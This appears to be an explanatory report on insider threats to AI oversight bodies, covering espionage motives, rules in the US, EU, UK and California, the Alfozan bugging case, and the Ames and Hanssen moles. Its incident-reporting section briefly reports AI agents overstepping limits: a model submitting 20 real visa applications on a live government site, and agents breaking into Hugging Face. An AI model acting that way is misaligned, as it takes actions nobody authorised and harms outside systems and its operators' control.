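# Insider threats to AI regulators and security agencies: leaks, moles and the vetting of officials

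## What is an insider threat, and how do spying, leaking and carelessness differ?

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation's information, premises or computer systems will use that access, deliberately or not, to cause harm. Unlike an outside attacker, an insider does not have to break in, usually knows which files matter, and may know how closely anyone monitors them. Intelligence agencies have studied the problem for decades because of spies in their own ranks, but companies and regulators face it too.

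Insider threats matter to AI policy because governments now receive confidential information about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Developers give them unreleased models, security documents and incident reports, and the officials who handle this material are insiders. The public bodies that test, regulate or inspect AI developers are new, and none has a long public record of insider cases. Most of the evidence comes from other institutions, especially American defence and intelligence agencies, so each comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it.

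### The official definition

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) defines an insider threat as the danger that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States". The harm can come through espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure, or the loss of an agency's resources or capabilities. President Barack Obama created the task force, which sets the US government's standards on insider threats, by executive order in October 2011.

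Because the definition includes people who cause harm "unwittingly", it covers both the analyst who leaves a laptop on a train and the paid agent of a foreign service. They differ greatly in blame but can do the same damage, since a rival who finds the laptop learns as much as one who bought its contents. The definition also depends on access rather than employment, so it includes contractors, subcontractors, consultants and staff on loan from other bodies. If an AI regulator hires an outside laboratory to run its tests, the laboratory's testers are the regulator's insiders.

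Britain came round to a similar view only recently. Until May 2023 NPSA, the National Protective Security Authority, which advises British organisations on personnel security, defined an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access or intends to. On that wording an honest civil servant was not an insider at all. The new wording takes in anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, which adds the official who resigned last year and still remembers what was in the files. (NPSA also uses "insider threat" for the dangerous person and "insider risk" for the likelihood and impact of harm, so British and American documents can mean different things by the same two words.)

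A body that holds companies' secrets needs a broader idea of harm than damage to national security. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016), a guide for organisations of any size, describes harm more broadly, as harm to the organisation itself, including theft of proprietary information and technology.

Under the 2011 order, insider threat programmes may not try to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. They therefore do not cover an official who reports wrongdoing through a lawful channel, even if the report embarrasses the agency. But the law may well not protect an official who gives the same facts to a newspaper.

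### Moles, leakers, profiteers and the careless

A mole is an insider who secretly works for a foreign state or a rival over a period of time. John Walker, a US Navy radioman with access to codes, did so for about twenty years before his arrest in 1985. The record suggests that foreign services did not plant most moles, although the word implies that they did. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for a research centre of the US Defense Department, examined 209 Americans involved in espionage-related offences. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 60% had volunteered. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later study from the same centre, starts from the premise that insiders rarely join an organisation meaning to harm it and instead change after they arrive.

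A leaker discloses information without authority to the press, the public or another outsider, as the contractor Edward Snowden did when he gave journalists secret documents about American surveillance. In *Why Spy Now?*, an essay in the CIA's journal, Wilder (2017) distinguishes leaking from espionage by what happens to the information and who manages the source. A spy passes secrets covertly, normally through a handler whose job is to keep the spy calm and undiscovered. Leakers want the information made public, are seldom paid, and have no handler to keep them steady. Wilder expects them to escalate in pursuit of attention until someone identifies them. The essay deals with self-serving spies and leakers, so its account should not be applied to every official who talks to a reporter.

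Officials can also misuse inside information for profit. Suppose an employee of an AI regulator learns that a flagship model has failed its safety tests and sells shares in the developer before the news is out. The employee has not dealt with a foreign state or a journalist, and may not have removed any document. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American association of agencies and contractors, classes such conduct as insider fraud in its *Categories of Insider Threats*. Espionage research, which counts people who removed information or passed it on, barely covers this kind of fraud, so an AI regulator has to look to other regulators for evidence about it.

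A careless official means no harm. An inspector might copy test results to a memory stick to finish a report at home, then lose the stick. Wilder calls the unintended disclosure of secrets "spilling", and only the lack of intent separates it from leaking. *Defining Insider Threats*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, separates complacent acts from unintentional ones. This distinction matters in practice because better software might catch a slip, such as sending the wrong attachment, whereas someone who knows the rule about memory sticks and ignores it has made a choice. ATARC's *Insider Risk Best Practices* (2025), by a working group on insider risk, gives examples of negligence such as mislabelling material or "piggybacking", where one person follows another through a controlled door.

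Some cases do not fit neatly into these categories. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, deliberately gave secret documents to a friend who told him they were going to Taiwan, when in fact they went to China. He knew he was breaking the law but was wrong about whom he was helping. Jaros and colleagues also needed a separate code for offenders who took material but made no apparent attempt to give it to anyone.

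### Why they do it

Security trainers usually teach motives through the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces its first appearance in print to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 1979. *All About MICE*, from ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, credits the CIA's experience and describes the four as what makes someone a manageable agent. MICE is therefore a recruiter's list of ways to gain influence over a person, and was never a theory of which employees will betray their employer.

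The acronym MICE stands for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Ideology includes political belief and loyalty to another country. Coercion covers blackmail and threats, sometimes against relatives. Ego is the wish to feel important, which a handler can easily satisfy with flattery. The acronym leaves out grievance, the resentment of someone passed over, disciplined or ignored, though it is very common in the cases. Herbig counted everyone in each period who had a given motive, however weak, so one person can appear in several rows.

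| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties (another country or cause) | 17 | 18 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 22 | 20 |
| Ingratiation (wish to please or help someone) | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Recognition or ego | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Thrills | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Coercion | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 offenders (55%) in the latest period Herbig covers. The 28% in Herbig's summary is money's share of all 134 motives that the coders recorded, not the share of offenders who had it as a motive.

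Most of the 209 had more than one motive (109 people), as did 45 of the 67 who began in 1990 or later. Of those 67, only seven were motivated by money alone and two by grievance alone. Bergersen is a fairly typical case. The man who paid him in cash and covered his gambling in Las Vegas had also become his friend, and held out the prospect of a consulting job after Bergersen retired.

Coercion is rare in the table. But that finding is about Americans, and it may not hold for an agency whose staff have close family living under a government that wants the agency's secrets.

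All of these numbers should be read with some caution, because the coders worked from press reports, books and other open sources, and Herbig concedes that ranking a person's motives is subjective. Offenders also tend to describe their motives as better than they were after they are arrested.

Motive alone explains little, since plenty of people want money or resent their managers and never sell a document. Wilder argues that spying takes a combination of a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity. Psychologists have repeatedly found psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity in spies. A looming bankruptcy, a divorce or silent rage at a slight can leave someone with these traits fixed on finding a way out, and betrayal starts to look like one if a buyer or publisher is within reach. In Wilder's view, the internet has changed opportunity most. A would-be spy in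 1980 had to approach a foreign embassy or agent, whereas a would-be leaker today can submit documents anonymously through a page that many news organisations provide.

### Classified information and other secrets

In the United States, information is classified when the government has determined, under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, that it needs protection against disclosure, and documents that contain it are marked. Much unclassified information could also do great damage if disclosed. American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, made software that controlled wind turbines, and nobody needed a security clearance to read the source code. According to the task force's 2016 guide, an employee in Austria gave that code to the company's largest customer, the Chinese firm Sinovel, for $20,000 and the promise of far more. American Superconductor had employed over 900 people,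 but by July 2015 it had about 250.

The protections that apply depend on whether the information is classified. The US government's 26 minimum standards for insider threat programmes bind agencies that have access to classified information. User activity monitoring, the recording and analysis of what staff do on their computers, is compulsory on all classified systems and on unclassified ones that hold information about weapons or military operations. Federal guidance recommends the same insider threat practices for other sensitive unclassified information, but the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) advises agencies to look for other legal authority to extend their programmes to such material. Herbig notes that economic espionage has its own criminal statutes, separate from those for classic espionage, and that different agencies usually handle the cases.

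A regulator will normally receive an AI developer's security plan or unreleased test results as trade secrets. Unless the government classifies them, the official who reads them may have no security clearance, and the network that stores them may not be covered by the compulsory monitoring. A foreign intelligence service would want them just as much whether or not they were classified.

Agencies use security clearances to help limit what an insider can reach. A clearance is a formal decision that a person may receive information up to a stated level, which in the United States means Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The decision rests on vetting, which means checking the person's history, finances, contacts and conduct. Clearances cannot be the whole defence, partly because some offenders never had one, and Herbig found their share growing.

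Need to know is the rule that a cleared person sees only what their current task requires. The *Insider Threat Job Aid*, which DISA, the Pentagon's information technology agency, wrote for senior leaders, lists need to know and clearance as separate conditions, and staff have to meet both. An inspector with a Top Secret clearance who is examining one company's model is not entitled to see the files on another company's model.

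Compartmentation means dividing information in advance so that no ordinary member of staff can reach all of it. It depends less on judgement than need to know, which requires somebody to assess each request correctly. This is because the files are kept in different places with different lists of readers. In an AI oversight body, the team that tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge might never receive the developer's security plan, and the team that reviews the plan might never have access to the model. The drawback is that people who cannot see each other's files will sometimes miss a connection between them.

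### The insiders nobody caught

Almost everything above about motives and behaviour comes from insiders whom the authorities discovered. Jaros and colleagues included only people who had been convicted or had pleaded guilty, which left them with 83. Herbig also includes some who defected or died before trial, but still depends on cases that became public. Herbig acknowledges that others remain secret or undiscovered.

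The true rate of betrayal is unknown because nobody has measured what share of offenders come to light. Herbig counts 209 known spies, so the true total would be about 232 if nine in ten are discovered and 836 if only one in four is. The task force's 2016 guide cites an estimate that close to 75% of insider thefts go unreported or undetected, but that figure mostly concerns businesses, combines thefts that a company hid with thefts it never noticed, and must be partly guesswork.

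A second difficulty does more damage to the research, because the spies who are caught may not be typical of all spies. Suppose there are 100 spies, half of whom spy for money and half from conviction. Sudden wealth attracts notice, so say investigators catch 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. A researcher who studies the 40 prisoners will find 30 who spied for money and report that three-quarters of spies do so, when the true share is half. The same distortion can affect any trait that makes a person easier to catch, including clumsiness. Jaros and colleagues found that most offenders' careers lasted less than two years, but a spy who goes undetected for thirty years is missing from the data throughout that time.

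Herbig groups people by when they began spying, and some Cold War spies entered the database only after 2008. The group that began in 1990 or later is therefore incomplete, and its most successful members are the most likely to be missing. Classic espionage, meaning passing secrets to a foreign government, made up 94% and 95% of cases in the two earlier periods but 78% in the latest. Herbig attributes the drop to the authorities' growing readiness to treat leaks, economic espionage and other offences as espionage, so part of the apparent change in spies' motives may reflect a change in whom the government charges.

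Neither study has a comparison group of honest employees. Jaros and colleagues report that 65 of their 83 offenders had shown at least one worrying sign before arrest, such as talking about the thefts or going through a serious upheaval in life. Without knowing how many loyal colleagues had shown similar signs, a security officer can't tell how well these signs distinguish offenders. According to the task force's own guide, an employee can show every indicator on its list and be innocent, or show none and still be a threat.

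## What do AI oversight bodies know, who wants it, and what rules protect it?

Officials can leak only what they have access to, so the insider risk at an AI oversight body depends first on what information it holds, which varies considerably by jurisdiction. American agencies get early access to models and a growing number of incident reports, mostly by agreement with the companies. The European Union can demand documents. Britain tests models by agreement, and California collects confidential reports under a state law.

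### The United States

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The tests, and presumably many of the scores, are therefore government secrets. The scores show how dangerous the NSA thinks each company's product is, which no developer could lawfully learn about its rivals.

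Under the order, developers can also volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure. Officials may therefore have a model well before its public launch. Press accounts, such as CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, tend to describe the arrangement as access before the public release instead. Officials also help select the partners, so they know who will get the model next.

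Only one clause of the order covers the protection of what developers hand over. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, without defining them or setting a penalty for a breach. A developer whose model leaked could not sue under the order, because its closing provisions create no enforceable rights against the government or its staff.

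The order left the details to a framework, which agencies had to finish by 1 August. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework is the document most likely to set out how American officials must guard against insiders in their own ranks, but outsiders cannot assess any vetting rules it contains. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argued that the government could publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep only its test methods classified, as it has done for decades with export controls on encryption. Her concern was accountability, but the proposal would also help security because agencies would have fewer secrets to protect.

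A separate part of the order creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, under the Treasury with help from the NSA and CISA. Its staff will coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. Until fixes are released, the clearinghouse will hold a list of flaws that attackers could use to break into computers.

The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that gathering model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. It also said that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and about the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. How much information the government holds will depend on how many of these questions companies agree to answer.

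The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian agency within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was receiving models long before the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used the flaws to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but until then a handful of officials knew how to attack a product that was on sale to the public.

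By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". That month it published voluntary practices for handling incidents with the NSA and CISA. The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* that the agencies want developers to share details of "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. They also want to hear about near misses.

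These reports could soon become compulsory. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate AI policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to MeriTalk (2026), the Force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, which puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027. In a statement relayed by UA.News in *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the Force already called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, although the coverage mentioned no means of enforcement or sanctions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the process.

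An incident report can reveal sensitive details about two organisations. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. But a full account of such an incident would explain where the developer's controls failed and how the outside system responded. Reports may also be passed on, and each new recipient is another potential insider. De Mooy mentions a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees of serious incidents.

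Under American law, the penalty for disclosure depends on what the official disclosed and to whom. Passing on national defence information can bring ten years in prison or more under the Espionage Act. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can bring 15 years under the Economic Espionage Act. But a federal employee who simply discloses a company's trade secrets without authority faces at most one year under the Trade Secrets Act, plus dismissal. An unclassified description of a laboratory's security could fall under the Trade Secrets Act, the weakest of the three, even though a foreign intelligence service would value it highly.

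### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand technical documentation, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike an American agency working under Executive Order 14409, the Commission does not rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

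The AI Office also receives reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies the governance of AI.)

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is the main rule on confidentiality. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including source code and trade secrets. Authorities may request only data that they strictly need. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The deletion rule is probably the most useful against insiders because it reduces the amount of data they could steal. EU officials also have a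 duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties, which continues after they leave office.

Article 78 does not require the AI Office to vet the people who read developers' files, though it does require security clearances in another case. When police, immigration or asylum authorities build certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documents must stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the appropriate clearance may see them. The article applies neither rule to frontier developers' documents. The Commission has its own security rules for staff and may well apply stricter checks, but the Act leaves that to its discretion.

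Outside experts have a separate set of conditions. The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, and Implementing Regulation 2025/454 governs what its members can see. Under the European Commission's *Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* (2025), which is Article 17 of that regulation, and the recital that accompanies it, access works as follows:

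1. A panel member whom the panel has appointed as rapporteur for a task asks for the information and explains why the task requires it. At least a third of the panel must support the request.
2. The AI Office considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, given the developer's interest in its trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission asks the developer for the information.
3. The rapporteur submits a declaration that they will use the information only for the stated purpose, and describes how they will keep it confidential.
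4. The AI Office can refuse access if it sees a reasonably foreseeable risk to security or confidentiality.
5. Otherwise it provides the information by secure means, for a limited time, to the rapporteur and the other contributors to that task.

This is a fairly strict version of need to know, since most of the panel never sees the documents. It is a weak check on character, because the third step relies on the expert's promise and a mole would readily sign the declaration. Article 17 requires no background check or clearance. The first step also has a small drawback, since a third of the panel learns that somebody has questions about a particular company before anyone has opened a file.

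### Britain and California

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no legal power to demand anything from developers, but it has received very sensitive material. In a September 2025 account, OpenAI described giving the institute's testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models trained not to refuse requests. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Someone with access to both the models and the reports would know how to get past the safeguards on a product with many millions of users.

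British secrecy law protects this material unevenly. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers particular subjects, such as defence, intelligence and international relations, and does not automatically cover a company's trade secrets. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to disclose trade secrets without authority for a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. An official who gave them to a competing British company might not break either act. Prosecutors would then have to rely on more general offences, and the developer could bring a civil claim.

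California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which may include models the public has never heard of. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. It also requires the office to restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know", and is more explicit on this point than the American executive order.

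The state may receive less information than one would expect. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The law requires a report of a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. A high threshold leaves the public less informed, but it also means the Office of Emergency Services holds fewer secrets that could be leaked or stolen.

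### Which secrets would do the most harm?

None of these laws ranks what the agencies hold, so the ranking below is a judgement based on how much damage an outsider could do with each item and whether the developer could undo the damage. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Holding | What an outsider could do with it | How long it stays useful | Who would want it |
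|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model indefinitely and train away its refusals | Until better models are freely available | States, rival firms, criminals |
| Access to an unreleased model | Use its abilities early, or train another model on its answers | Until the developer closes the account | States, rival firms, criminals |
| Algorithmic methods | Build better models for less money | Months or years | States, rival firms |
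| Unpatched weaknesses | Defeat a model's safeguards, or break into other software | Until someone fixes them | States, criminals |
| Descriptions of a laboratory's defences | Plan a theft of weights or methods | Until the laboratory changes its security | States, criminals |
| Release dates and test results | Trade shares, time a competing launch, publish a story | Usually until the announcement | Traders, rival firms, journalists |

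Weights come first because a developer can't recall a copied model the way it can reset a stolen password. But an oversight body may never possess them. Executive Order 14409 provides for "access", and testers can do much of their work through a connection to the developer's servers. Government use of the models could change this. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Running a model on a classified network cut off from the internet would normally require a copy of the weights on that network.

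Algorithmic methods are hard for security officers to protect because a good idea about how to train a model might fit on one sheet of paper or in a tester's memory. The weights of a large model are an enormous file, so monitoring software may detect their transfer. Methods still rank below the finished model because whoever receives them also needs chips, data and skilled engineers, but states and large rival firms have all of these.

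The placement of unpatched weaknesses in the table is the most debatable. A way around one model's safeguards does limited harm, and the developer may close it within days. But if the clearinghouse held an unfixed flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use, that flaw could be more dangerous for a few weeks than anything else in the table.

A leaked description of a company's defences does harm indirectly, by making another theft easier. It may stay accurate for a long time, because a company can patch software overnight but needs months to rebuild a server room or change who has access to what. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a security plan would also learn which attacks are not worth trying.

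Release dates are at the bottom because exposing them endangers few people, although they may be what officials are most likely to misuse. Many people know them, they fit in a text message, and the buyer needs no technical skill. Government decisions can move prices too. De Mooy notes that in the two months after the June order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. An official who knew of either in advance could have bet against companies that depended on those models. The temptation will grow as developers list their shares, and Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026.

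Journalists and spies want different information. Journalists would be interested in failed safety tests, incidents that a company hushed up, and the secret American framework. The public may have a good claim to know some of this. A security plan would usually make a poor news story, but a foreign intelligence service would want it far more than an embarrassing memo.

A leak also makes companies less willing to share information with government. Where sharing is voluntary, as it mostly is in Washington and London, a developer whose test results are leaked to a newspaper can send less next time. The AI Office is less exposed to this risk because it can compel disclosure, but companies that distrust it may still answer its questions as narrowly as the law permits.

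### Is one oversight body worth more than one developer?

By recruiting one official at an AI oversight body, a spy could get secrets from every developer it oversees. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the security plans of five developers, and each attempt to recruit a suitable insider has a 20% chance of success. To get all five plans from the companies, the service must recruit an insider at each one, and the chance of that is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If one official at the oversight body can read all five plans, the chance is 20%.

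The example slightly overstates the advantage of targeting the oversight body. Five attempts at companies and one attempt at the oversight body both yield one plan on average, since five times 20% is one. But the five attempts take more effort and carry more risk for the foreign service, because each person it approaches might report it to the authorities.

The oversight body also produces secrets. Its staff compare models that no outsider can test together, so they know which developer is ahead and whose safeguards are weakest. In the United States, they also know what the NSA can measure. A firm that learned the threshold for a covered frontier model could try to keep its own model's scores just below it, and a foreign government could learn which abilities of its own models American tests would miss.

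An oversight body's knowledge of a model is shallower than its developer's. The developer's engineers work with training code and weights every day, while officials mostly get documents that the developer wrote for them and a few weeks' access to a model. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to copy one company's best model would therefore do better to recruit inside the company, though an official would be the better recruit if it wanted a comparison of the whole industry or a list of the industry's weak points. All of this assumes that one official can read everything, which compartmentation is meant to prevent.

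### The Alfozan case

The most prominent recent accusation against an AI industry insider concerns a company employee rather than an official, and no court has ruled on it. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The US Department of Justice set out the allegations in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it on about 28 September. Security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there.

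OpenAI executives also used the room to brief government officials, according to an FBI affidavit described in ABC News's *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The affidavit states that a hidden camera recorded Alfozan checking the device. Prosecutors added in an October memorandum that executives had met officials there in the days around the installation, CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If that is right, a recorder in a company's office could have captured the government's side of a confidential conversation, and vetting government staff would not have prevented it.

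In the same memorandum, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a Saudi AI initiative, and that he had agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. He earned $385,000 a year and had received a $2.2 million grant of shares. When the FBI arrested him, he had a one-way ticket for a flight to Riyadh three days later.

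In November, prosecutors also said that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cited the Financial Times in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi Arabian authorities* (UA.News, 2026) adds that he allegedly uploaded some files to Dropbox and used AI to transcribe recordings, which he sorted by date and content. In earlier filings, according to Antena 3, prosecutors alleged that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

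Prosecutors say Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, but a device installed on 28 September could not have covered that period. They also say his phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and they describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. They said the electronic devices that investigators found in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box, Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. The lawyers also said that his wife had left the country because of immigration rules. His contacts may also have an innocent explanation. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee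 and had spoken of hoping to return home one day to work in the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and is not charged with espionage. In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, as The Times of Israel reported in *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. About a week later one of the prosecutors said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements could be true, because he could have had the material without stealing it, but they don't settle whether he committed espionage or stole trade secrets. OpenAI said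 in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October, troubled by the Saudi consulate's offer to pay the whole bond. On 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Prosecutors asked the next day for the release to be revoked, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported a hearing on the request for 3 December. Alfozan's lawyer says he has complied with every condition and will not flee (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). The trial judge has set a date of 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*,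 2026), but the defence has since said it will seek a delay.

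## How have moles inside security agencies worked, and why were they found so late?

The Alfozan case may never establish whether he worked for a foreign state. Courts and official inquiries have established much more about moles inside security agencies. Some went undetected for more than fifteen years, though one would expect colleagues in such agencies to notice a betrayal quickly. The cases below come from the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Estonian defence ministry and Austria's former domestic intelligence service.

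### Aldrich Ames, CIA

In September 1983 the CIA put Aldrich Ames in charge of the branch that reviewed its Soviet operations for signs of betrayal. He had access to every CIA case involving a Soviet intelligence officer worldwide, and to the agency's plans against the KGB and the GRU, the Soviet Union's civilian and military intelligence services. Much of what follows comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994).

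Ames had a legitimate reason to meet Soviet diplomats, because he was helping a CIA field office judge which of them it might recruit. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, supposedly to see one of them, Sergey Chuvakhin, and gave the duty officer an envelope for the senior KGB officer there. In it he described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The CIA believed the KGB controlled all of them, so Ames thought he was giving away nothing of value. He included a page from an internal directory with his own name highlighted, and asked for $50,000. Chuvakhin handed him the cash on 17 May.

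CIA officer Aldrich Ames later said he had meant to sell secrets to the KGB only once. His divorce had left him with about $46,000 in obligations, though he admitted his finances were never truly desperate. But on 13 June, without a request from the KGB or a promise of more money, he gave his Soviet contact, Chuvakhin, documents that identified more than ten of the best CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. He had carried the papers out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that guards no longer examined packages. Some of those sources could have exposed him, and he admitted that he wanted them out of the way.

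The KGB and its successor paid Aldrich Ames roughly $2.5 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*, at least ten intelligence sources died because of him, and he compromised more than 100 operations.

The CIA had plenty of warnings about Ames's conduct. Security staff had to help him home from a Christmas party in 1973. In 1976, on his way to meet a Soviet source, he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train, and apparently got only a verbal reprimand. A supervisor in Mexico City recommended an assessment for alcohol abuse, which led to a single counselling session. In 1984, when Ames announced that he would marry a Colombian, counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive post. The head of operations accepted the recommendation, but the committee found no record that anyone acted on it. Ames later paid cash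 for a $540,000 house and bought a new Jaguar, on a salary below $70,000.

By the end of 1985 the CIA knew that it was losing Soviet sources at an extraordinary rate. But a small team, later joined by the FBI, did not notice until 1992 that large deposits in Ames's bank account followed his meetings with Chuvakhin. Investigators eventually found more than $1.3 million that he could not have earned. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994. People who worked on the case still disagree about how much a Russian source helped at the end of the investigation.

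### Robert Hanssen, FBI

Robert Hanssen volunteered to spy for Moscow three times. In November 1979, eight months after he joined an FBI squad in New York that worked on Soviet counterintelligence, he took a package to a GRU officer at a Soviet trade organisation. He stopped in 1981, when his wife caught him reading a message from the GRU in their basement. In October 1985 he wrote to the KGB under the name "Ramon Garcia" and worked for it until December 1991. In 1999, short of money again, he resumed spying.

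The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) reports that the secrets Robert Hanssen gave away included American strategies for nuclear war, the names of dozens of human sources and thousands of pages of classified documents. His spying contributed to the execution of at least three people. He received at least $21,000 from the GRU, then at least $500,000 and three diamonds from the KGB, and another $50,000 in 1999. Money was only part of his motive. He also craved recognition, had been fascinated by espionage since childhood and was confident he could get away with it.

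His access grew even though his career was declining. After he failed as a manager, the FBI made him a liaison officer at the State Department, where he spent six years with a few hours' work a day and no performance appraisals. He had a terminal on his desk connected to the FBI's case system, and he used it to read about the bureau's most sensitive espionage investigations and to search for his own name and address. The system could record such searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless someone had already made an allegation.

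Hanssen was often careless, and the inspector general rejected the idea that he was a master spy. He put KGB cash in a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' computers, then reported it himself and said he was demonstrating poor security. His managers believed him. When FBI technicians found password-cracking software on his computer years later, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer.

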